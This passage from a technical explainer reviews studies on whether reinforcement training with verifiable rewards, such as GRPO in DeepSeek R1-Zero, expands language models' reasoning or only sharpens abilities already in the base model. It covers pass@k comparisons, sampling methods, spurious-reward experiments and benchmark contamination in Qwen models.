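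R1-Zero still scored higher than its base model, and Liu and colleagues' own comparison found that it corrected most of the base model's wrong answers. Their finding is also what we would expect from the reinforcement gradient, which can only strengthen text that the model sometimes writes. DeepSeek's conclusion is closer to theirs than the talk of an aha moment suggests. Guo and colleagues write that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions and a reliable check can unlock. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that it is premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside these models.

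### A bias toward long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues' second objection concerns the growing length of the answers, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. The GRPO formula given earlier divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token then counts for −0.0058 in the short answer and only −0.00058 in the long one. The update therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones and, for the same reason, favours short correct answers over long ones. Over many steps, a model can learn to write at length when it doesn't know the answer.

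The team removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They called the corrected method Dr. GRPO and compared it with the original on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers got longer under both methods as rewards rose. Once rewards began to level off, answers kept getting longer only under the original method. The correction made wrong answers much shorter and left accuracy about the same. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), another team found that its performance results followed the same pattern under either method.

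It is doubtful that the bias explains much of what happened to R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues took the formula from the DeepSeekMath paper, and the one in the revised R1 paper has no division by length. That doesn't settle the matter, because they also found five public reinforcement programs whose code divides by length although the formula behind it does not. Their measurements of R1-Zero are more informative:

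| Average length in characters | V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long, and wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones before and after. If the bias had driven the growth, wrong answers should have lengthened much more than correct ones. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out answers that hit the length limit and because the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder. Still, a bias that favours brevity in correct answers does not explain well why those answers grew so much.

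### Model-written reasoning in the base

A more serious difficulty is that V3-Base may have learned from other models. If its pretraining text included many step-by-step solutions by GPT-4, for example, then the claim of "no reasoning examples" would be true only of the reinforcement stage.

DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that the pretraining text consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose, even in the last phase, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They add that the text was rich in mathematics and code, which exposed the model to a great deal of written reasoning. The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), contains the same disclosure.

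Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told Nature's referees R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Outsiders cannot check this because DeepSeek has not published the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* faults the study for this lack of openness.

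Dates and scores limit how much such text could explain. If the base model's training text really ended in July 2024, it can't have included output from o1, which OpenAI announced that September. The best OpenAI model whose answers it could have included was GPT-4o, which scored far too low on AIME for copying it to explain a score of 77.9%. But copying such answers could have taught the base model to set out its steps and check them, which would have given reinforcement training better attempts to select from.

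The team also ran a control with Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Reinforcement therefore works on a base model released too early to have been trained on a reasoning model's output. The control doesn't rule out help from older models' solutions, which Alibaba used heavily in its mathematical models, and its AIME 2024 score is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

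### The same training on an older base

R1-Zero is a fairly clean measurement of what reinforcement does to V3-Base. DeepSeek did not test whether the same 101,000 GPU-hours would have done anything similar for a base model trained on the text available in 2022, which had a smaller amount of curated mathematics and almost no model-written solutions.

There are signs that the result would have been much worse with a weaker base model. Early in the project, Guo and colleagues tried reinforcement on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models also began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The team concluded that reinforcement needs a large model. But Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, though it is as small as the 7-billion-parameter model, so its heavily mathematical pretraining may have made up for its size. Liu and colleagues'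 results also suggest that such pretraining helps. Reinforcement raised a small Llama model's average on five mathematics tests by 3.5 points, and by about 20 when they first gave it further pretraining on mathematical text.

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why the base model's initial ability matters so much. If a model solves a problem in 15.6% of attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one correct one. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly every group provides no learning signal. A developer with a weak base model could start with easier problems and work up to harder ones, but the early failures at 7 and 16 billion parameters suggest that such a model may stop improving well before it reaches AIME-level problems.

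## Sampling base models hundreds of times

During reinforcement training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model may have learned to solve problems that its base model could not, or it may have become reliable on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which of these happens in smaller models. They let each model attempt a problem up to 1,024 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If the base model solves the same problems given enough attempts, reinforcement training made the model more likely to solve problems that were already within its reach.

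Shao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement training did not raise DeepSeekMath's pass@k, though they studied only one model on two tests. The new study, from April 2025, covered several model families and found that base models eventually overtake their reinforced versions as the number of samples grows.

### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, the base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the reinforced versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which applied GRPO to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two models with stronger AIME scores, DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B. Oat-Zero-7B came from Liu and colleagues, who had corrected GRPO's length bias. The six tests ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME 2024 and included Minerva, a set of science and mathematics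 problems from the paper on Google's Minerva model.

Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, was 0.6 for both. The team drew 128 answers per problem on most tests and 1,024 on AIME.

The reinforcement-trained models scored higher on every mathematics test when each model had one attempt per problem (k=1), but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k=128. On AIME 2024, the base model eventually passed the reinforcement-trained model even where it had started nearly 30 points behind. In one 7-billion-parameter pair, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, including all 19 that the reinforcement-trained model solved.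 Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, although the starting models there had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems to track pass@256 as it progressed. The table gives their results for GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The new problems are 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
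|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. After that, the model gained 16 points on its training problems and 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4. Much of the late decline looks like overfitting to a small problem set. When the team compared six reinforcement algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ended between 2.1 points below the base model and 0.6 above it. So the evidence that this training failed to expand the range of problems the model could solve is stronger than the evidence that reinforcement shrinks that range.

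The crossing may occur because reinforced models give less varied answers, so extra attempts help them less. Yue and colleagues raised the reinforced model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. They also showed that the test can detect expansion. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k.

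However, the training runs were small. The 450 steps produced about 460,000 answers, while R1-Zero's training produced 5.3 million, used 80,000 questions and started from a far larger base model. These curves therefore don't show how R1-Zero would perform on a similar test.

### Checking the reasoning

A base model might reach a correct answer by accident. With 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would solve more than half of the AIME problems, so Yue and colleagues looked at the reasoning as well as the answers.

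They first measured how natural the reinforced model's answers look to the base model, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability the base model gives to token $t$ after the problem and the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the base model gave every token a probability of 1, and a higher perplexity means the tokens were less probable on average. The reinforced model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's answers, so they resembled the answers the base model was most likely to write. But the comparison used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

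The team also read solutions by hand. They first removed AIME problems that are easy to guess by asking a 7-billion-parameter base model for answers without any reasoning and dropping the problems it occasionally got right, which left 18. They then read all of each model's correct solutions to the problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had seven such problems. One was ambiguous because the solution skipped steps, and five of the other six had at least one valid chain of thought. For the reinforced model, four of six did. On the hardest solvable GSM8K problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25, and the reinforced model for 23 of 25.

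That is reasonable evidence for GSM8K but weak evidence for AIME. Readers can also easily miss errors in such solutions. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the method is sound but the model makes two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, and it reaches the right answer, 73.

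### Lucky guesses

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such cases distort the comparison. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. With thousands of solutions to judge, they used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and checked its reliability manually. They compared DAPO-32B with its base model, one of the pairs whose curves had crossed on AIME 2024. By the stricter measure, the reinforced model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024.

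This weakens the claim that the base model could already solve everything, but the result depends on how the chains are judged. Wen and colleagues count a chain as correct only if it is accurate and complete, so a base model that reasons properly but leaves out steps may fail. Lucky guesses also cannot explain the programming results, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Results in programming conflict too, since Wen and colleagues point to another team that found a lasting advantage for its reinforced model on recent problems.

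They also prove a theorem about why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model writes a correct chain with probability $p$. A correct chain leads to the right answer with probability $a$, and a flawed one does so with a lower probability $b$. For large groups of answers, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct chains and }\ \frac{-p(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for flawed ones,}$$

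where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p=0.1$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, a correct chain gets an average advantage of 1.87 and a flawed one gets −0.21. Training therefore favours good reasoning on average, even though an individual flawed chain with a lucky answer still earns a full reward. But if $p$ is zero, there are no correct chains to favour. The theorem explains how reinforcement makes valid reasoning more common, and that is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that the reasoning was there to begin with.

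### Longer training and problems with many steps

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, raises a different objection, that earlier experiments trained on a single subject and stopped too soon. The team trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the starting model failed at every k they plotted, up to 256, while the trained model succeeded. They concluded that reinforcement training can find solution paths entirely absent from the starting model. They acknowledged that pass@k at large k fell on other tasks.

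The starting model had already been trained on R1's solutions, so it was not a base model in the usual sense. Failing 256 times also does not show that a model would always fail. A model with a true success rate of 1.2% on a problem has about a 5% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Failing every attempt at every problem in a task is much stronger evidence of a very low success rate, but such a rate can have a mundane cause.

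Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, all of which must be right, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the problem about once in $10^{20}$ tries, too rarely for anyone to observe. If reinforcement training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model solves the problem $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of the time. The problem then looks newly solvable, even though the base model could already perform every step.

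| Success at each step | Success on the whole problem | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10^20 | 0% |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 1% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 18% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | 100% |

Most of the change in pass@256 comes as the success rate per step rises from 60% to 80%, so a moderate gain in reliability can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. The usual definition counts this as expansion, which is fine for a user who needs the problem solved, but someone who wants to know whether reinforcement training invents new methods should use a different term. The example treats the steps as independent, whereas real models sometimes notice and repair an early mistake, which would make long problems easier than these figures imply.

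At the one success in $10^{20}$ attempts in this example, every group of answers would be entirely wrong, and the model would learn nothing from the problem under GRPO. It would have to practise the steps on shorter problems first. On a problem with two steps, each with a 10% chance of success, it would succeed 1% of the time, and a group of 16 answers would have a 15% chance of containing a success. This kind of progress might never appear in a study that trains on a narrow range of problems, which is a point in *ProRL*'s favour.

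It also exposes a weakness in the perplexity test. If a 1,000-token solution had 20 decisive tokens with a 10% probability each, and the base model was certain of the rest, the solution's perplexity would be 1.05, close to the minimum, although the model would write it only once in $10^{20}$ attempts. An answer made mostly of familiar text can therefore have low perplexity even if the base model would almost never produce it.

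### A curriculum with a teacher

In June 2026, another team tried to produce expansion deliberately. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. At the start of each round, they sampled the model 256 times on each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They picked 20 to 43 problems that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts, or not at all, and had a teacher model write careful solutions to them. They then fine-tuned the model on those solutions and trained it with GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

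Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts each. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that they had solved before.

It is hard to tell whether the teacher or the reinforcement caused the gains, because the study includes no run with the teacher's solutions alone and no run of the curriculum without them. GRPO cannot learn from a problem that the model always fails, so the teacher's solutions were the only direct training signal on the hardest problems. DeepSeek's Dev1 had already shown that a few thousand copied solutions can improve a base model considerably. But each model in this study saw only 60 to 103 teacher solutions over all three rounds,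 and the gains appeared on different problems. Most likely, the teacher supplied some first successes and reinforcement made them common.

Ordinary GRPO, with no teacher, also produced a large rise in one case, taking Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the 33.3% the model reached with the curriculum. But the starting scores look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted as a judge, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt here and only 15.2% of MATH-500. A tight limit on answer length would explain this, but the paper does not state the limit. If the limit cut answers off, part of the rise in pass@256 could come from the model learning to finish within it. The paper's pass@1 figures also differ between tables (63.9% and 46.1% for the same model on MATH-500), so they are best left aside.

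### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Pass@256 has little practical value without a program to pick out the correct answer. A stronger test of the sharpening view is whether a base model can match a reinforced one when it can give only one answer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to achieve this without any training, answer checker or extra data.

If reinforcement only makes a model's most likely solutions more likely, raising the base model's probabilities to a power should have the same effect. Karan and Du sample whole answers $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha}$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the base model writes $x$. Later work that follows their method uses $\alpha=4$, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

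Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token, but the result is different. Suppose that a first step A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and a first step B leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. At the matching low temperature, A has weight $0.4^4$ and B has weight $0.6^4$, so the model chooses B 84% of the time. Under the sharpened distribution, B's weight is only $0.3^4+0.3^4$, so the model chooses A 61% of the time, because A leads to the single likeliest solution. Sampling from the sharpened distribution therefore helps to avoid steps that look promising but lead to many mediocre continuations.

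Computing the sharpened probabilities exactly would require a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead. The model writes part of an answer $x$, picks a random position in it and rewrites everything from there on, which gives a candidate $x'$. It accepts the candidate with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\},$$

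where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. After several such rewrites, the model extends the answer by another block and repeats the process.

On MATH-500, three small models using the sampler, two of them from the Qwen family, came close to versions trained with GRPO. On HumanEval, a programming test that the GRPO training didn't cover, the sampler did better than GRPO. It also kept answers varied, so pass@k stayed well above that of the GRPO-trained models.

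The method requires extra computation for every question. In the version with 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block, each rewrite replaces half of the current text on average, so an answer that fills all the blocks requires about 43 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) calls the resulting delays impractical and offers a method that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewriting at random positions wastes computation because only a few points in a solution involve a real decision.

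The method has not done as well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base and got 13.75% on AIME 2025, against 13.33% when the model took the most likely token each time. On the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0% and the simpler method 11.1%. The method also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%. A base model's most likely answers are often correct on tasks it is fairly good at, but on AIME they are mostly wrong, so sharpening them cannot help. Reinforcement training has the advantage of checking the answers.

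### Votes over randomly changed models

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, replaced reinforcement training with an even cruder method. They made 5,000 copies of a model, added small random numbers to each copy's parameters, and tested every copy on 200 training problems. They then answered each test question by a vote among the best 50 copies.

Five of the six language models in the study had already been instruction-tuned, so most of the results are weak evidence about base models. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3. Its MATH-500 score rose from 31.3% to 59.3%, compared with about 52% after GRPO. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, its score rose from 9.8% to 30.2%, compared with 28.8% for GRPO. On a programming test, it scored 40.5%, well below GRPO's 58.5%.

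Gan and Isola gave each method the same amount of training computation, but their main comparison sets 50 votes against a single answer from the GRPO model. When reinforced versions of the instruction-tuned Olmo model also voted, their accuracy on Countdown rose from under 70% to about 79%, closing much of the gap with the random copies' 85%. The GRPO runs may also have been weak, since one halved the base model's score on Olympiad problems. Part of the gain came from fixing the format of answers rather than from better reasoning. In a breakdown for one Qwen model on GSM8K, the gain consisted of 19.0% of the questions that the original model had solved but written in the wrong format, and 12.3% that it had got wrong.

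The method uses 50 times as much compute per question as a single answer, plus about a million trial answers to choose the copies. Gan and Isola were able to remove most of the compute needed per question by fine-tuning one model on the 50 copies' solutions. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the fine-tuned version solved 74.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 76.4% for the full vote and 58.8% for the original model.

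They took their results as evidence that pretraining leaves a large model surrounded by specialist models, which a random search of nearby parameters can find. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (October 2026) reproduced the gains and found that most of them do not require changing the parameters. In one variant, they left the parameters unchanged and gave each voter a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. In another, they took a vote among 50 ordinary samples. The table shows their scores for the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 model, in percent.

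| Test | Single answer | Random parameters | Random token preferences | Ordinary voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |

Ordinary voting accounts for 14 of the 17 points that random parameters added on MATH-500, and for all of the gain on Countdown. Gan and Isola had reported a much lower 66.8% for ordinary voting on Countdown, so its score seems to depend heavily on how the samples are drawn. Selecting which random copies vote still helped with weaker models. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 37.4% with selected copies and at most 34.3% with ordinary voting.

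These results concern short answers to fairly easy problems. Gan and Isola capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and neither team tested AIME or GPQA. Voting had barely helped GPT-4o on AIME 2024. It works when the correct answer is the most common one, or nearly so, which is usually not the case on hard problems.

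## Qwen and Llama under the same reinforcement training

If reinforcement mostly makes a base model's existing abilities more reliable, base models with different pretraining should respond differently to the same reinforcement. Several teams have tested this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3 models. The two families come in similar sizes, but Qwen's training text contains much more mathematics. This is especially true of the Qwen2.5-Math models, whose training text includes many model-written problems and solutions.

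### Four habits in a number puzzle

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models went through the same 250 steps of PPO, with four attempts at each puzzle. They started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

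Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate from about step 30. To find out why Llama's did not, the team used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the models' answers: checking a result (verification), abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), splitting a problem into parts (subgoal setting) and working backwards from the target (backward chaining). Before reinforcement training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and more often even than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times Qwen's size and rarely backtracked.

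The team then gave Llama the habits it lacked in two separate experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned it on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed the habits. In the second, they continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages that contained them. The table shows how each version did on Countdown after the same reinforcement training.

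| Llama's preparation | Score after reinforcement |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Solutions with the reasoning left empty or filled with placeholder text | 30–35% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | level with Qwen or better |
| Solutions showing all four habits, all with wrong answers | same as with correct answers |
| Web pages rich in the habits | about level with Qwen |
| Web pages with almost none of the habits | limited improvement |

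The most surprising result is that the examples Llama saw before reinforcement training could all have wrong answers. They only had to teach it a way of searching that sometimes led to success, because reinforcement could then reward the successful attempts. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain plenty of correct arithmetic, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the quality of the examples is unimportant.

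The web-page experiment is a better guide to pretraining. Another Qwen model had rewritten both sets of pages as questions, thoughts and answers, so the difference in results cannot come from the format or from imitating Qwen's style. Gandhi and colleagues call the habits necessary for this kind of improvement. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from one small model in each family and a puzzle that rewards trial and error. After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement training strengthened verification and backtracking while the other two faded, so the useful habits probably vary by task.

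### Rewards with no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the reward as well as the base model. (Rulin Shao, who led this study, is not the Shao who led DeepSeekMath.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using five rules for rewarding answers. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
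|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the untrained model's most common one out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third rule, the team kept only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer again. The random rewards were unrelated to the model's answers, yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers.

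Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little or got worse when trained with random and wrong rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. At the time, many researchers were testing new kinds of reward mainly on Qwen models. Rulin Shao's team repeated two such methods, one of which needs only a single training problem, and found that they also worked on Qwen but mostly failed on other models. A 20-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

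The team's explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code. Before this training, 65% of its answers included a Python program and a prediction of its output, although the model could not run code. Of these answers, 60.9% were correct, compared with 35.0% of those without code. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the model used code in about 90% of answers or more. Across all the rewards, 58% of its improvement came from problems on which it had switched from ordinary language to code.

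A simpler experiment, which involved no training, supports this account. It made each model begin its answer by saying that it would use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, because its code was worse than its ordinary reasoning. Reinforcement training made that model use code less, and 94% of its improvement came from problems on which it had stopped using code.

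Code use cannot fully explain the gains. When the team withheld rewards from any answer containing the word "python", rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting its answer in a box no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. The team suggests that many wrong answers are close to the right ones, so rewarding them still encourages mostly sound reasoning. When correct answers were rewarded, by contrast, code use rose at first and then fell, while the model's accuracy without code improved.

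### How random rewards can push in one direction

Random rewards can shift a model's behavior in a consistent direction under GRPO, an effect that Rulin Shao and colleagues traced to the clipping in GRPO's formula. Without clipping, the updates should cancel on average, because random rewards produce advantages that average zero.

The clip acts on $\rho$, the ratio of a token's current probability to its original one. Once $\rho$ rises above $1+\epsilon$, the clip switches off further upward pushes but leaves the downward ones. Below $1-\epsilon$, it does the reverse. With random rewards, the average push on the token is then

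$$G(\rho)=\begin{cases}+\mu, & \rho<1-\epsilon\\[2pt] 0, & 1-\epsilon\le\rho\le 1+\epsilon\\[2pt] -\mu, & \rho>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number. This looks symmetrical, but a probability can't exceed 1. Take a token that started at 0.85, with $\epsilon=0.2$. The upper limit is 1.02, which the token can never reach, while the lower limit is 0.68. The clip can therefore correct a fall but never a rise, and on average the token becomes more likely. A token that started at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either one. The net effect is that the model does more of what it was already likely to do, which raises the score only if those habits are good ones.

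When the team removed the clip, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. This is consistent with the clip causing the gains, though training without it was unstable and some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads probability across tokens. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism open. The February 2026 revision by Rulin Shao and colleagues presents the clip as the explanation and adds that large gains from random rewards on Qwen do not necessarily reflect better capabilities.

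### Testing Qwen's memory of MATH-500

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. In one example with an even shorter excerpt, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the original question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model reproduced the remaining 40% exactly.

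| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model usually can't answer a question after seeing only part of it, so this is strong evidence of contamination. Qwen's score dropped sharply on newer tests, which rules out the possibility that it is just good at guessing how mathematics problems end.

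To see what reinforcement does without memorised answers, the team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, with separate runs for 5-step and 10-step problems. Exact answers were often long decimals, so they gave partial credit for being close:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

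where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 50.2 to a problem whose answer is 50 earns 0.898.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better in one attempt than it had in the best of 16 before this training. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on 5-step problems that mostly disappeared on 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with correct rewards, and it never passed the best of its 16 original attempts.

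Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers to MATH-500. Their arithmetic test is less decisive than they suggest, because random rewards could instead have amplified a useful habit, such as writing Python programs. Writing a program doesn't help much with multiplying long decimals if the model can't run it, so there may have been no useful habit to amplify in the arithmetic test. Both explanations therefore predict that random rewards would fail on that test.

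AIME offers a fairer comparison because its 2024 and 2025 exams have the same format. Rulin Shao's team found that correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score by 15.3 points and random rewards by 10.2. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have seen, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On a 30-question exam, 4.5 points is little more than one question. Most of the benefit of uninformative rewards therefore seems to depend on familiar problems.

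Memorised answers do not fully explain the MATH-500 gains. Rulin Shao's team found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. But when they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised some answers and also routines that it applies when the wording is familiar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorisation shortcuts in particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it correctly only after training, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain.

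Part of the gain also came from a starting score that the prompt format had lowered. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the question came in the official chat format, which those models had not learned to use. On MATH-500, much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could get without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a reinforcement-trained model should at least beat the base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in its prompt. Alibaba reported that the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.4% on the full MATH test, six points above the starting score in *Spurious Rewards*.

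The contrast between Qwen and Llama holds despite these objections. Countdown has no published answer key comparable to MATH-500's, and Gandhi and colleagues' two models started at the same level. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards again improved Qwen more than Llama. But Qwen's MATH-500 scores are not a reliable measure of how much its reasoning improved. This also weakens some of the evidence for sharpening in the previous section, where several methods nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 with Qwen models. The R1-Zero results are less affected because R1-Zero started from a different base model and made its largest gains on harder tests.

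### Mathematical text for Llama

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides the mathematical text they were trained on, so comparing the finished models can't isolate the effect of that text. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore changed Llama's training text and kept the reinforcement training the same.

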